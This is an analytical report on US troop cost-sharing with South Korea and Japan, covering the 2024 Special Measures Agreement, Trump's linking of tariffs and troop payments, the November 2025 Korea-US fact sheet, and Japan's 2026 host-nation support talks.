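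Both main parties backed the agreement in the foreign affairs committee, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes motion on ratification of Korea-US defense cost deal* (2024). The full National Assembly approved it by 173 votes to 36 on 28 November, and it took effect the next day, just over seven weeks before Trump's inauguration.

### Who can walk away

Congress never voted on the agreement. The Biden administration made it as an executive agreement, which a president concludes on his own authority. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief and in foreign relations as the legal basis, and no statute or treaty.

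The agreement binds both countries equally under international law. It has no withdrawal clause and ends on 31 December 2030 unless both governments extend it in writing. They can also amend it in writing, but an amendment has to go through the same domestic procedures as the original. A South Korean president who gave in to a demand for more money would presumably have to take the increase to the National Assembly. This is useful in a negotiation, because he can truthfully say the decision is not his alone.

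An American president has more freedom under US law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, has argued that presidents can withdraw from international agreements on their own authority and change some of them. No court has settled the question. Congress could try to prevent a withdrawal, as it did in 2023 when it barred presidents from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty without its approval, but it has passed no such law for the SMA. If Trump declared the SMA over, he would probably break international law, but it seems unlikely that anyone in Washington would make him reverse the decision.

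However, he would gain nothing by it, because without an SMA the default rule in the SOFA applies, and Washington would lose more than a billion dollars a year. South Korea would save money by leaving, but it has promised to pay under a ratified agreement, and it depends on the troops.

The difference matters more for new promises. If a president offered relief in another executive agreement, his successor could abandon it about as easily as Trump could abandon the 2024 agreement. South Korea's commitments would be harder to undo once the National Assembly had ratified them.

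### "One-stop shopping"

On 8 April 2025 Trump spoke by phone with Han Duck-soo, South Korea's acting president. Trump (2025), in *Statement on the President's Telephone Conversation With Acting President Han Duck-soo*, wrote that they had discussed the trade surplus, tariffs, shipbuilding, sales of American natural gas, a pipeline in Alaska and payment for "the big-time military protection we provide". He said he was also raising non-trade subjects with other countries, and described "one stop shopping" as "a beautiful and efficient process".

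The next day Trump said that payments for troops had nothing to do with trade, but that he would include them in the trade talks because it made sense to put everything for each country into one package, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Trump Ultimately Mentions Han Defense Costs... Tariff Offensive Pressures with 'Package Deal'*. He had just suspended a 25 per cent tariff on South Korean exports for 90 days, leaving a basic rate of 10 per cent.

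This is issue linkage, in which agreement on one matter depends on agreement on another. Trading relief on troop costs for chip limits would work the same way, except that Washington would be making an offer as well as a threat.

Seoul tried to keep troop costs and tariffs separate in the negotiations. It had good reason to, since a binding agreement strengthened its position on troop costs, while Trump could raise tariffs when he liked. In early July the new president, Lee Jae-myung, sent his trade minister to Washington to discuss cars and steel, while his national security adviser, Wi Sung-lac, held separate talks with Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea's "All-Court Pressing" vs. U.S. "One-Stop Shopping"* describes this as a deliberate strategy of leaving each field to its own experts.

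On 7 July Trump sent Lee a letter announcing that the 25 per cent tariff would apply from 1 August. The next day, at a cabinet meeting where he also announced plans for semiconductor tariffs, he complained that South Korea paid very little for the American troops stationed there. He said he had told the Koreans, "I think you should pay us $10bn a year", according to Newswav's *Trump insists South Korea pay more for its defence*.

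Trump was telling a story about his first term, so several outlets' reports of a new demand for $10 billion seem too strong. According to The Independent's *Trump claims South Korea ‘went crazy’ over defence demand*, he said he had asked for $10 billion and South Korea "went crazy" but agreed to $3 billion. His officials had asked for about $5 billion at the time, and there is no sign that American negotiators have proposed $10 billion since.

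The figure would also be very hard to justify. It is about nine times what Seoul pays and about twice the annual cost of the entire US presence in South Korea from 2016 to 2019, so Washington would make a large profit even allowing for some inflation since then.

Seoul made no counter-offer on the payment. An official said the twelfth SMA was in effect and "should be complied with and implemented", according to Asia News Network's *US President Trump ramps up pressure on South Korea with defence spending*.

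### Did Biden cancel billions of dollars?

Trump justifies reopening the agreement by claiming that Joe Biden gave away money South Korea had already agreed to pay. The details change each time. In 2023 he described a deal for "full payment". In April 2025 he said South Korea had begun paying billions during his first term, until Biden "terminated the deal". At his summit with Lee on 25 August 2025, he said Biden "gave up billions of dollars", according to the transcript from CNN (2025). By August 2026 he was saying that South Korea had agreed to $3 billion a year, with further rises in the next two years, and that Biden had immediately rescinded the deal.

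None of these versions is true. South Korea began paying in 1991. The only SMA that Trump's first administration signed was the one-year deal for 2019, worth less than $1 billion, and it expired more than a year before Biden took office. Biden therefore had no Trump agreement to cancel. His administration signed two agreements, both of which raised the payment. The Korea specialist Andrew Yeo told CNN's fact-checker, Dale, that "there was no deal that was 'terminated'" (*Trump falsely claims Biden ‘terminated’ South Korea deal Biden actually made*). Dale counted at least five false claims in the August 2026 version (*Every single part of this Trump story about South Korea is wrong*).

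The most generous reading is that Trump is counting money he demanded as money the US was receiving. Biden did settle for less than Trump had demanded, but South Korea had never agreed to pay that amount.

The false story could still affect a bargain. If Trump believes that Seoul owes $3 billion a year, he will see accepting the agreed payment of a little over $1 billion as a gift of nearly $2 billion, and he will want something substantial in return. Seoul thinks it would be getting nothing, because it already has a signed agreement at that price. A trade works best when each side gives up something the other values more, but here Trump would be giving up something he values more than Seoul does.

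### The price held, but other things moved

AsiaOne reports that South Korea is paying the agreed sum, about 1.52 trillion won, in 2026, and that Trump still argues it pays too little while Seoul still answers that the agreement should stand. The attempt to reopen the SMA thus left the payment unchanged, although Seoul made much larger commitments on investment and defence in a separate package in November 2025.

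The binding agreement probably helped Seoul. It gave South Korean officials a simple answer to US demands, and Washington needed their consent to change it. But Trump may also have decided that raising the payment was not worth much effort. He could get far more money out of South Korea with tariffs than with any plausible increase in the SMA, so it would be a mistake to credit the agreement's legal force alone.

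The agreement also left Seoul open to pressure on other matters, because it sets what South Korea pays but not how many US soldiers are stationed there. Hwang (2026), in *Under Trump, US troop assignments rise elsewhere but fall in Korea*, found that the United States had 22,332 active-duty personnel assigned to South Korea on 30 September 2026. That was 959 fewer than in December 2024 and the lowest number since the Pentagon's records began in 2008. South Korea was the only one of the five largest hosts of American troops where the number fell over that period. Another 6,000 or so troops rotate through the country, which brings the total close to the usual figure of 28,500.

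In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress barred the Pentagon from spending money to cut US troops in South Korea below about 28,500. The ban lifts 60 days after the secretary of defence certifies that the cut serves national security and that he has consulted allies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-South Korea Alliance* (2026). The 28,500 includes troops on rotation, so Washington can replace permanently assigned soldiers with temporary ones and still comply.

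In August 2026 Trump also cut back joint military exercises, citing his good relationship with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and mentioning Seoul's refusal to join the American war with Iran. In *Trump sees South Korea as a dependency, not indispensable partner*, Cronin (2026) lists this quarrel among several cases of American pressure on Seoul. In another, South Korea had already pledged $350 billion of investment under a deal when Trump threatened to restore 25 per cent tariffs because the National Assembly was slow to ratify it. Seoul would probably remember that threat when weighing a new American promise.

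### What relief could add before 2031

The United States has already agreed not to reopen the payment before 2031, so promising this again would offer nothing new. Seoul might still make a small concession in return, if only so that Washington raises the subject less often. Dropping the $10 billion figure would be worth even less, since South Korea has no obligation to pay it and has shown no intention of doing so.

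A lower payment could save South Korea at most about 6.9 trillion won ($4.9 billion) from 2027 to 2030. That assumes Washington waived the whole payment, which would otherwise have risen by the maximum each year. The saving would equal roughly 4 per cent of the Future Fund that the government proposed in 2026 for excess tax revenue from chips. A cut of a tenth to a fifth, which is much more plausible, would save between $120 million and $250 million a year.

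Washington could also offer to extend the present terms beyond 2030, which the agreement allows if both governments consent in writing. New SMAs usually start with a jump in the payment. If it rose by 2 per cent in 2031 instead of another 8.3 per cent, Seoul would save about 100 billion won ($74 million) that year and a similar amount in each year after it. The larger benefit would be protection against another demand like the one in 2019. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor will probably negotiate the thirteenth SMA, and an extension signed now would set the terms before Seoul knows who that will be.

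Before 2031, Seoul is mainly exposed to tariffs and troop cuts. A US promise not to use either to get more money would be worth more to Seoul than any of the offers above. It would also restrict what an American president could do on trade and defence, a much bigger concession than relief on troop costs.

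## The November 2025 package of investment, tariffs and defence between Washington and Seoul

Trump's "one-stop shopping" eventually produced a deal. In November 2025 the two governments published a non-binding joint fact sheet in which South Korea promised to invest in the United States, buy arms and increase its defence budget. Washington promised to lower tariffs and support South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. The package left the SMA unchanged, but it is the closest recent model for trading troop costs for chip limits because it put industrial and military promises in one document. A year later Seoul had received tariff cuts but almost none of what it wanted on security.

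### Why Seoul stopped keeping trade and security apart

In April 2025 Seoul wanted to keep tariffs separate from troop costs, to protect the payment terms it had just ratified. South Korea also had an acting president until the election in June, and he was in a poor position to make defence promises that his successor would have to keep.

By July the new government had changed its mind. Wi Sung-lac, the national security adviser, came back from Washington and told reporters on 9 July that he had proposed treating trade, investment, arms purchases and security as a package. Different officials still ran each set of talks, but Seoul now wanted Washington to consider the results together.

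Wi explained the reasoning most plainly in a briefing after the deal, as Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Arms Purchases, Support for U.S. Forces Korea Are Not Additional Concessions* reported. He said Seoul had to put a number on what it already contributed, and it used that number to get the concessions it needed. In a negotiation about tariffs alone, South Korea would have earned no credit for buying weapons or providing land for bases. Seoul also had requests that no trade minister could have obtained, above all fuel for nuclear-powered submarines.

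President Lee sounded less enthusiastic. According to The Korea Daily's *The Korea-U.S. fact sheet and what it means*, he described an involuntary negotiation to keep losses down, in which "our greatest weapon was to endure". If Trump was going to link the subjects anyway, Seoul might as well get something in return. Lee Jae-min, an expert at a Seoul roundtable covered by Park (2026) in *S. Korea must engage separately with Democratic Congress, Republican administration*, said Washington had used tariffs to pressure its allies for more than a decade. On that view, Seoul could not have kept the subjects apart by waiting for another president.

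There is still a good argument for handling tariffs and troops in separate deals. Writing in *The U.S.-South Korea Joint Fact Sheet* (2026), a Korea Economic Institute of America journal issue on how to carry out the package, In Hyo Seol warns that South Koreans like the alliance but can turn against it quickly when it seems to impose burdens without benefits. Putting a tariff dispute in the same deal as the troops makes that more likely.

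### The terms

The two governments agreed the outline in late July 2025. Washington would cut its tariff on South Korean goods from 25 to 15 per cent, and Seoul would invest $350 billion. They then argued for three months about cash, because the Trump administration wanted the money up front and Seoul feared that this would cripple its economy. Trump and Lee announced a deal at their summit in Gyeongju on 29 October, and the fact sheet followed on 14 November. These are the main terms in the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025):

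| Item | Terms | How firm the promise is |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $150 billion in shipbuilding, $200 billion in other strategic projects | Seoul may ask to change the timing and amount of the $200 billion |
| General tariff | 15% on most South Korean goods, cars and car parts | Washington "will" apply it |
| Chip tariffs | No worse than the terms for a comparable exporter | Washington "intends" to provide this |
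| Defence budget | 3.5% of GDP | A plan that Seoul "shared", with no target year |
| Arms purchases | $25 billion of US equipment by 2030 | Seoul "committed" to it |
| Support for USFK | $33 billion | A plan that Seoul "shared", with no years |
| Submarines | Approval to build them, help in finding fuel | Further talks must settle the details |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | US support for a process leading to both | Subject to US law |

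### Investment and tariffs

The shipbuilding money may consist largely of loan guarantees, according to the Congressional Research Service. The other $200 billion comes under a memorandum that ministers signed on 14 November. Seoul need not pay more than $20 billion of it in any year (over fifteen times what it pays towards US troops), and may ask to pay less or later if the payments destabilise the won. Even at $20 billion a year, paying the full sum would take ten years, so most of it would fall due after Trump leaves office in January 2029. The two countries split the profits equally, but the split is adjusted in Seoul's favour if a project looks unlikely to repay its costs within 20 years.

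Most South Korean goods used to enter the United States duty-free under the two countries' free trade agreement. In return for its commitments, Seoul therefore got a smaller tariff increase, and South Korean exporters are still worse off than at the start of 2025.

### Chips stayed out of the investment fund

Washington first asked for much more than $350 billion. Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's policy chief, said the larger sum had included semiconductors. The two sides could not agree on that sum, so they left chips out of the fund and returned to the July figure, as Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2025) reported. Seoul also refused to open its farm markets further, to protect rice and beef. It was willing to promise ships, weapons and a great deal of cash, but it protected chips much as it protected rice. This is a bad sign for a limit on chip output, although asking Seoul to invest in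 American chip plants is different from asking it to produce fewer chips.

In the package's clause on chip tariffs, the United States stated that if it puts Section 232 tariffs on chips or chipmaking machines, it intends to treat South Korea at least as well as any country that later signs a deal covering at least as much chip trade as South Korea's. Taiwan is the obvious candidate. Washington decides which deals count, and the clause does not cap the tariff, whereas the United States capped its tariffs on medicines at 15 per cent. The clause gives Seoul some protection against a rival getting a better deal, but it did not prevent new American threats of chip tariffs in 2026.

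Seoul would probably want similar protection in any agreement on output. Samsung and SK Hynix would lose customers to Micron if the American company could keep expanding, so South Korea would have good reason to insist that its limit be no stricter than any other country's.

The fact sheet contains nothing about limiting chip production. In an article in the Korea Economic Institute of America's journal issue, ChangHee Kim proposes that the two allies jointly control exports of AI infrastructure. Such controls would affect who can buy the hardware but would not limit how much of it companies make.

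### The defence budget and arms purchases

The defence budget is by far the most expensive item after the investment. South Korea spent 61.2 trillion won on defence in 2025, or 2.32 per cent of GDP, according to Financial News' *South Korea Makes Largest-Ever $25 Billion Purchase of U.S. Advanced Weapons* (2025). Reaching 3.5 per cent would have taken about 31 trillion won more that year, roughly twenty times the annual troop payment. The newspaper expects Seoul to reach that level by 2035 if the defence budget grows by 7.7 per cent a year and the economy by 3.4 per cent in nominal terms. The 7.3 per cent budget rise for 2027 is slightly below that pace.

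The $25 billion of arms purchases is less of a concession than it looks, because South Korea would probably have spent as much without the deal. Wi said Seoul had only put a price on weapons it had already decided to buy, and the South Korean procurement agency confirmed that its plan for 2025 to 2029 included that amount. F-35A fighter jets account for more than 9 trillion won (about $6 billion), and the rest includes transport helicopters, airborne command aircraft and ship-launched missile interceptors. South Korea would spend $4–5 billion a year on American arms, up from a little over $3 billion in the late 2010s.

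### What the $33 billion counts

The figure for USFK covers no stated period, but it comes straight after the promise to buy arms by 2030, so a reader could easily assume the same deadline. Over five years it would come to $6.6 billion a year, about six times the current SMA payment, which is why it looks at first like the huge increase that Trump has wanted since 2019.

Wi said there was "nothing new" about the $33 billion figure. He described it as an estimate of everything South Korea will provide over ten years, including land, roads and water supply. The SMA payment makes up about $10 billion of the total. In March 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service said it was unclear how the $33 billion related to the twelfth SMA, and suggested that Congress might ask which years and kinds of support the figure covers.

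Older official counts support Wi. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense put all direct and indirect support for USFK in 2018 at about 2.9 trillion won. The SMA payment was 960 billion won of that, or a third, which is nearly the same proportion as in Wi's figures. His total of $33 billion, then worth about 48 trillion won, is on the high side. Ten years of support at the 2018 level, with the SMA payment raised to its 2026 amount, comes to about 35 trillion won. But official counts vary a good deal, and the ministry's *2018 Defense White Paper* gives 3.4 trillion won for 2015, even without the cost of building Camp Humphreys. If the $33 billion covered only five years, Seoul would need to provide more than 9 trillion won a year, about three times either count.

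The $33 billion almost certainly restates the SMA payment and indirect support that Seoul already gives, so Trump got a large number to announce without South Korea spending any new money. But the estimate doesn't specify a number of years, and a future American negotiator could treat it as a promise of cash. Spread over ten years, it is $3.3 billion a year, close to the $3 billion that Trump wrongly says South Korea once agreed to pay.

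### Submarines and nuclear fuel

Lee called nuclear-powered submarines a decades-old dream for his country. Washington approved their construction and promised to work with Seoul to find fuel, but the two governments at first disagreed on where to build them. Trump wanted them built at a South Korean-owned shipyard in Philadelphia, while Wi said the talks had always assumed construction in South Korea. The Congressional Research Service notes that the project could require a new nuclear cooperation agreement under American law. Some US officials expect South Korea to use the submarines to help counter China, which Seoul may not want to do.

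Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel, and reprocessing recovers usable material from spent fuel. Both can also produce material for bombs, and South Korea's existing nuclear agreement with the United States stops it from doing either. Wi said Washington had agreed to begin a process that would let South Korea gain the authority to do both. When reporters asked whether South Korea would have the same rights as Japan, he said further talks would have to settle that.

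Washington was vaguer about the troops, promising an "enduring presence" without giving a number. The U.S. Department of Defense's *57th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2025), which the two defence ministers issued on the same day, also omitted the usual commitment to the current level of 28,500 troops.

### Slow investment and stalled security talks

Ji (2026) reports in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington* that Seoul has admitted its investment delays held up the security talks, which have been stalled since early June 2026. Trump and President Lee met in New York for half an hour on 22 September and welcomed "significant progress" on the investment. The journalist Lee (2026) was more sceptical in *US midterm clock raises stakes for South Korea’s $200 billion investment talks*, writing that Seoul's own reviews of the projects had barely begun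 to settle which risks South Korean taxpayers should bear.

Seoul has a good reason to approve projects slowly. If it accepts a bad one to please Washington, South Korea could lose billions of dollars, and a submarine agreement would not recover that money.

By November a South Korean newspaper reported in a headline that the fact sheet had not advanced a single step in a year of implementation (박 (2026), in *‘팩트시트 이행’ 1년간 한발짝도 못 나가… 한·미 현안 동력 잃나*). That is too harsh on tariffs, which Washington had cut, but fairly accurate on security.

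### The August order to cut exercises

On 16 August 2026, hours before the annual Ulchi Freedom Shield exercise was due to begin, Trump ordered the Pentagon to "substantially reduce" joint exercises with South Korea. Pitas, Lawder and Kim (2026) reported in *Trump orders Pentagon to cut back military exercises with South Korea* that Trump cited the cost of the exercises, the hostile signal he thought they sent to North Korea, Seoul's refusal to join the war with Iran, and his good relationship with Kim Jong Un.

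Ulchi Freedom Shield is one of the allies' two main annual exercises, and planners had scheduled it for 11 days. The two militaries cut it short, according to CBS News' *U.S., South Korea cut short their joint military drills at Trump's direction* (2026). Kim (2026) reported in *Drills cut by Trump are central to the US-South Korea alliance* that many experts feared this would harm the combined forces' readiness and eventually weaken the alliance.

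Nine months earlier, the two defence ministers had decided to make these exercises more effective. They had also planned that in 2026 they would certify the headquarters that will command the combined forces under a South Korean general. The allies have used the summer exercise for such assessments before, so the cut may delay the transfer of wartime operational control, which the fact sheet was meant to speed up.

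Trump did not cite slow investment as a reason for the August order, so the order is weak evidence that Washington was punishing Seoul for falling behind on the package. It is better evidence that a package does not settle which subjects Washington will raise next, since the fact sheet does not mention Iran. The complaint about cost dates back to at least 2019, when Washington wanted Seoul to pay for joint exercises. The SMA has never covered those exercises, so an American promise to leave the SMA payment alone would not have prevented the August order.

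### The midterm elections

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took Republican Senate seats in states including Texas and Kansas, according to Korea Pro's *Trump’s $350 billion South Korea deal faces a Democratic Congress test* (2026). Prime Minister Han Seong-sook told the National Assembly that she did not expect very significant changes, because both American parties value the alliance. She conceded that the victory was much larger than expected.

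The Democratic sweep of Congress seems mostly unhelpful for Seoul. Yi (2026) points out in *Korea reassesses trade, security ties after Democrats sweep US Congress* that South Korea is unlikely to get its commitments reduced much, because Democrats also want foreign investment and American jobs. The submarines and the change to the nuclear agreement that Seoul wants in return may now be harder to obtain, since they may need support in Congress. Experts at the Seoul roundtable expected worries about the spread of nuclear weapons to complicate the talks. One of them, Cho Hyun-dong, said closer oversight by Congress could make the whole fact sheet slower to carry out.

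Congress already has some control over the transfer of wartime command. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 bars the Pentagon from completing the transfer in a way that departs from the agreed plan, unless the secretary of defence gives the same kind of certification that troop cuts require.

Trump keeps his powers over tariffs and diplomacy. According to *Why US midterm results may bring little relief for South Korea* (Teo, 2026), he may threaten more tariffs, push harder for a gas project in Alaska, or make a deal with North Korea that leaves Seoul out. The 2020 US election helped South Korea because the new president dropped the demand. This time, Trump stays in office until January 2029, with less power to deliver what he promised.

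### How delay in one promise holds up another

The fact sheet does not make submarine fuel conditional on investment, and it binds neither government. Ji describes the commitments as intertwined but not legally conditional on one another. Most of the security items are promises to keep talking, and Washington would lose very little by stopping. American officials who want faster investment can press for it by postponing the next meeting about submarines. The fact sheet also has no timetable linking the promises, such as a set amount of investment by the time of a fuel agreement, so each government can always point to something the other has not yet done.

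Asia Business Daily reported that the two countries' defence ministers agreed the communique on 4 November 2025, but that the governments held it back for ten days to wait for the fact sheet.

Seoul's admission is good evidence that the linkage caused some of the delay in 2026. It probably did not cause all of it, because nuclear submarine agreements take a long time even between close allies with no trade dispute. Australia, Britain and the United States took eighteen months to produce a detailed plan after announcing their submarine partnership in 2021.

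The pressure is also uneven. If Washington delays on submarines, Seoul can slow its investment, but that risks a tariff increase. Trump can raise tariffs quickly, and he cut a military exercise at a few hours' notice.

One part of the package did have a clear condition. Washington would cut its tariff on South Korean car parts from the first day of the month in which Seoul submitted its investment bill to the National Assembly. Anyone could check whether that had happened, and Seoul knew exactly what it would get. Even so, Trump later threatened to restore the 25 per cent tariff over the Assembly's slow approval of the bill, although the condition required Seoul only to submit it.

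A chip output limit would be fragile inside a package like this. Seoul could loosen the limit if the submarine talks stalled, or Washington could demand more money for its troops if a shipyard project ran late, and neither would be breaking a rule. A separate agreement with one condition, such as no new payment demand while output stays below the ceiling, would be easier to enforce. This relief would also be easier to deliver than submarines, because a president can drop a payment demand without changing nuclear law or asking Congress, although he could revive it just as easily.

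## Japan: the demands of 2019 and 2026 for a far larger payment

Washington wants Japan to pay about three times the present sum after the current Special Measures Agreement expires in March 2027, a demand it could drop. Trump also demanded far more in his first term, and Tokyo avoided meeting that demand by waiting for the 2020 American election.

### From sympathy to a record payment

Japan made its first voluntary payments in 1978, when the yen was rising fast and US forces' dollars bought less and less Japanese labour. Shin Kanemaru, then head of Japan's Defence Agency, spoke of showing the Americans sympathy, and the payments became known as the "sympathy budget". Much of the money has gone to wages for Japanese base workers and to barracks and family housing, according to 中国侨网's *美军“保护费”涨两倍！日方：难以接受* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Japan's Kyodo news agency.

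The first SMA, in 1987, followed another jump in the yen, from about 240 to the dollar in 1985 to about 150. In 1991 Japan agreed to take over the base workers' basic pay and the utility bills in stages. The payments reached their record of 1.3521 trillion yen over fiscal 1996 to 2000, or about 270 billion a year.

The timing suggests that Tokyo may have paid more to calm American anger over trade. The first SMA came when the United States was running a huge trade deficit with Japan, and only months after the two countries' 1986 chip agreement. In September 1990 the House of Representatives voted by 370 to 53 to start withdrawing troops unless Japan paid the full cost of hosting them. David Bonior, a Democrat from Michigan, where carmakers were losing sales to Japanese rivals, had proposed the measure. Japan signed a more generous SMA four months later. Da (2026), in *US demand of troop funding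 exposes Tokyo's anxiety*, writes that the payments served for years as "a lubricant for bilateral relations". Da gives no example, and the article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper that often dwells on strains in the alliance.

There are simpler explanations, though. A strong yen made Japanese wages expensive for the Pentagon regardless of how Congress felt about car imports, and the 1990 vote came during the Gulf crisis, when many members were angry that Japan had offered so little help. The payments do not seem to have eased trade disputes either. Within three months of signing the first SMA, Japan faced punitive American tariffs on its electronics because of the chip dispute. Tokyo probably gained some goodwill in Congress, but there is little sign that Washington gave up a trade demand in return.

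The payments then fell for years. In fiscal 2015 Japan paid 189.9 billion yen ($1.56 billion), about 30 per cent less than the yearly average in the late 1990s. Roll Call (2015), quoting Reuters, noted that the Finance Ministry still wanted further cuts to restore the public finances. By early 2020, however, the payment had risen to 197.4 billion yen.

This fall is evidence for a trade involving relief, because it shows that Washington has accepted lower payments from Japan for long periods. In South Korea, by contrast, the agreed sum in won did not fall between 2005 and 2019. If anger over trade had pushed Japan's payments up, the fall could be explained by Americans worrying more about China by then. Japan's slow growth and rising public debt could explain it just as well.

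### The eight-billion-dollar demand

Reports differ on how many times its existing payment Trump wanted Japan to pay in 2019. The South China Morning Post's *Donald Trump reportedly wants Japan to quadruple payment for US troops* put the demand at $8 billion a year. Kyodo reported that John Bolton had asked for five times the existing payment when he visited Tokyo in July, and that Japan had refused. Stars and Stripes reported that the defence minister, Taro Kono, denied Kyodo's report. Bolton's memoir also gives $8 billion, which Asia Business Daily noted was 3.2 times what the American side thought Japan was paying.

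These accounts probably describe the same demand measured against different payments. The American side counted $2.5 billion a year of Japanese support, while Japan had budgeted about $1.8 billion. The $8 billion demand is about four and a half times the Japanese figure, so Kono's denial of a fivefold request is compatible with Bolton's account.

The sum was close to the entire cost of the US presence. According to GAO figures, the American and Japanese governments together spent about $8.4 billion a year on US forces in Japan from 2016 to 2019. Trump's demand for $5 billion from South Korea was also close to the full cost there, so both demands may have started from the idea that the host should pay for everything.

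It is less certain that American negotiators ever formally proposed the figure to Japan. Asia Business Daily's *Japan to Reject US Demand for Significant Increase in Military Base Cost-Sharing* (March 2020) says the administration had never specified an exact amount, and that Tokyo was basing its negotiating strategy on whether Trump would win re-election that November.

The timing suited Japan because its SMA ran until the end of March 2021, ten weeks after the next president would take office. Tokyo could wait for the election result with its agreement still in force. Seoul also used delay against Trump, but its agreement had already lapsed. Da writes that Tokyo put off the talks until Joe Biden was in office. Japan then signed a one-year deal with a 1.2 per cent rise, followed in January 2022 by the present five-year SMA.

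Japan's support for fiscal 2022 to 2026 totals 1.0551 trillion yen, or about 211 billion a year. The annual figure is 7 per cent more than the payment of early 2020 and 22 per cent less than the average in the record years. It was worth $1.8 billion at the exchange rate of January 2022, about 115 yen to the dollar. Trump's demand for $8 billion had raised the payment very little.

### The tariff talks of 2025

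Trump raised the subject again on 16 April 2025, in the first round of talks about his new tariffs. Two days later the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, said the two governments were sharing the costs appropriately under their agreement, according to Asia Business Daily's *'US Forces in Japan Costs' Raised by Trump*. His defence minister, Gen Nakatani, said there was "no reason for us to make any changes" during the agreed period, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

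In early May the administration asked Japan to pay a larger share. Tokyo considered adding tens of billions of yen for base facilities, according to Reuters' *Trump administration asked Japan to increase share of costs of US troops* (2025), which cites the newspaper Asahi. Many Japanese officials doubted that a modest rise would satisfy Trump. At about the same time, Nikkei reported that security was not on the agenda of the tariff negotiations, according to The Asia Business Daily. So Trump could bring up troops in meetings, but Japan kept the subject out of the formal talks.

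This separation largely worked. Japan settled the tariff dispute in July 2025 by promising to invest $550 billion in the United States, and left the SMA unchanged. Like Seoul, Japan held that a signed agreement should remain in force until it expired, but Japan's agreement had less than two years left.

Japan called off a meeting of Japanese and US foreign and defence ministers, due on 1 July 2025, after Washington raised its request for Japanese defence spending from 3 to 3.5 per cent of GDP. The Financial Times reported this, citing unnamed sources, according to The Korea Times' *Japan scraps US meeting after Washington demands more defense spending, FT reports* (2025). By September the Japanese government was preparing for the SMA talks and hoping to avoid a large increase because money was tight, according to The Japan Times (2025).

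### The negotiations of 2026

Officials held preliminary discussions on 9 July 2026, and a US delegation led by Heide Fulton of the State Department went to Tokyo for working talks at the end of the month. The Japanese officials included Mondo Yamamoto of the Foreign Ministry. According to Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S. Begin Working-Level Talks on Host Nation Support* (2026), the Americans wanted Japan to pay more for protecting US bases, improving their facilities and securing enough Japanese workers. Further rounds followed in both countries in October.

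Both sides' figures came out in mid-November.

| | Five-year total (yen) | Yearly average (yen) | Yearly average at 160 yen to the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1996–2000, agreed | 1.35 trillion | 270 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Fiscal 2022–2026, agreed | 1.06 trillion | 211 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Fiscal 2027–2031, Tokyo's figure | about 1.5 trillion | about 300 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Fiscal 2027–2031, Washington's demand | over 3 trillion | over 600 billion | over $3.8 billion |

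Even Tokyo's own figure would be a record in yen. Japanese officials see some increase as hard to avoid, according to 凤凰网's *日本拟每年多交890亿“保护费”，美方不满意：得多给4220亿才行* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Asahi report. Japan Today reported that a diplomatic source told Kyodo 3 trillion yen would be difficult to accept but that "there is a possibility to pay around 1.5 trillion yen". This looks like an unusually early disclosure of what Japan can afford, and it gives American negotiators good reason to treat 1.5 trillion yen as the least they will get.

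In dollars, however, Tokyo's offer is hardly an increase. The yen has lost more than a quarter of its dollar value since January 2022, so 300 billion yen a year is worth about $1.9 billion. The current payment was worth $1.8 billion when Japan agreed to it. *U.S. Seen Demanding Tripling of Japan's Host Nation Support* (2026), another Jiji report, quotes a source who said that exchange rates alone would raise the amount to about 1.5 times the previous level.

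That source's reasoning is convenient for Japan but a little odd, because most of the money pays Japanese wages and utility bills in yen. A weaker yen does not raise a base cleaner's wages by 40 per cent, though it does raise the cost of imported fuel and American training equipment. The rest of the increase makes sense mainly as a way to keep the payment's dollar value steady. Washington may care about that, although a weak yen also makes its own spending in Japan cheaper.

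Measured the same way, the American demand is roughly double the dollar value of the 2022 agreement and less than half of the $8 billion that Trump wanted in 2019. A demand for three times the payment is still extreme, but this time Japan could conceivably pay it.

### Three trillion or four?

Зеркало.az's *Трамп требует от Японии втрое увеличить расходы на американские военные базы* (2026), published in Azerbaijan on 25 November and citing Nikkei, puts the American demand much higher, at more than 4 trillion yen, or about $19 billion.

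Those two amounts do not match, and the figure of 4 trillion yen is almost certainly a slip. The same article converts 300 billion yen to about $1.9 billion. At that rate, $19 billion is 3 trillion yen, and 4 trillion yen would be more than $25 billion. According to the article, Washington also wants Japan to pay about three times as much as now, which comes to 3.2 trillion yen. It adds that Tokyo will pay no more than half of what the Americans want, and Tokyo's 1.5 trillion is half of 3 trillion.

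Other reports support the lower number. A week earlier, the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri had also put the demand at more than 3 trillion, according to 环球网's *美国要3倍，日本：能不能打五折……* (2026). *Japan-U.S. Defense Ministers' Meeting to Be Postponed* (2026), a Jiji report from 1 December, still put it at about 3 trillion. There is no good evidence that Washington raised its demand in late November.

### Bunkers instead of cash

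Tokyo wants to spend much of any increase on making US bases harder to destroy. It is considering moving some base functions underground, strengthening buildings against explosions and electromagnetic attack, and spreading facilities out so that one strike does less damage. The negotiators have discussed adding new categories of spending to the SMA for this purpose and using the money Japan spends on facilities under the SOFA more broadly, according to 中国侨网.

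Japan has less to fear from a new category of payment than South Korea did in 2019. Shelters would stay in Japan, Japanese builders would presumably do most of the work, and the bases would be more useful if China or North Korea attacked. Construction also ends at some point, unlike a wage bill. In July the Americans asked for better protection of their bases, so Tokyo can present work it wants anyway as a concession.

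Зеркало.az reports that some people in the Japanese government see the payments as a stimulus for the domestic economy. According to Da, some Defence Ministry officials stress the benefits to base workers and construction companies, while others think Japan already pays its fair share.

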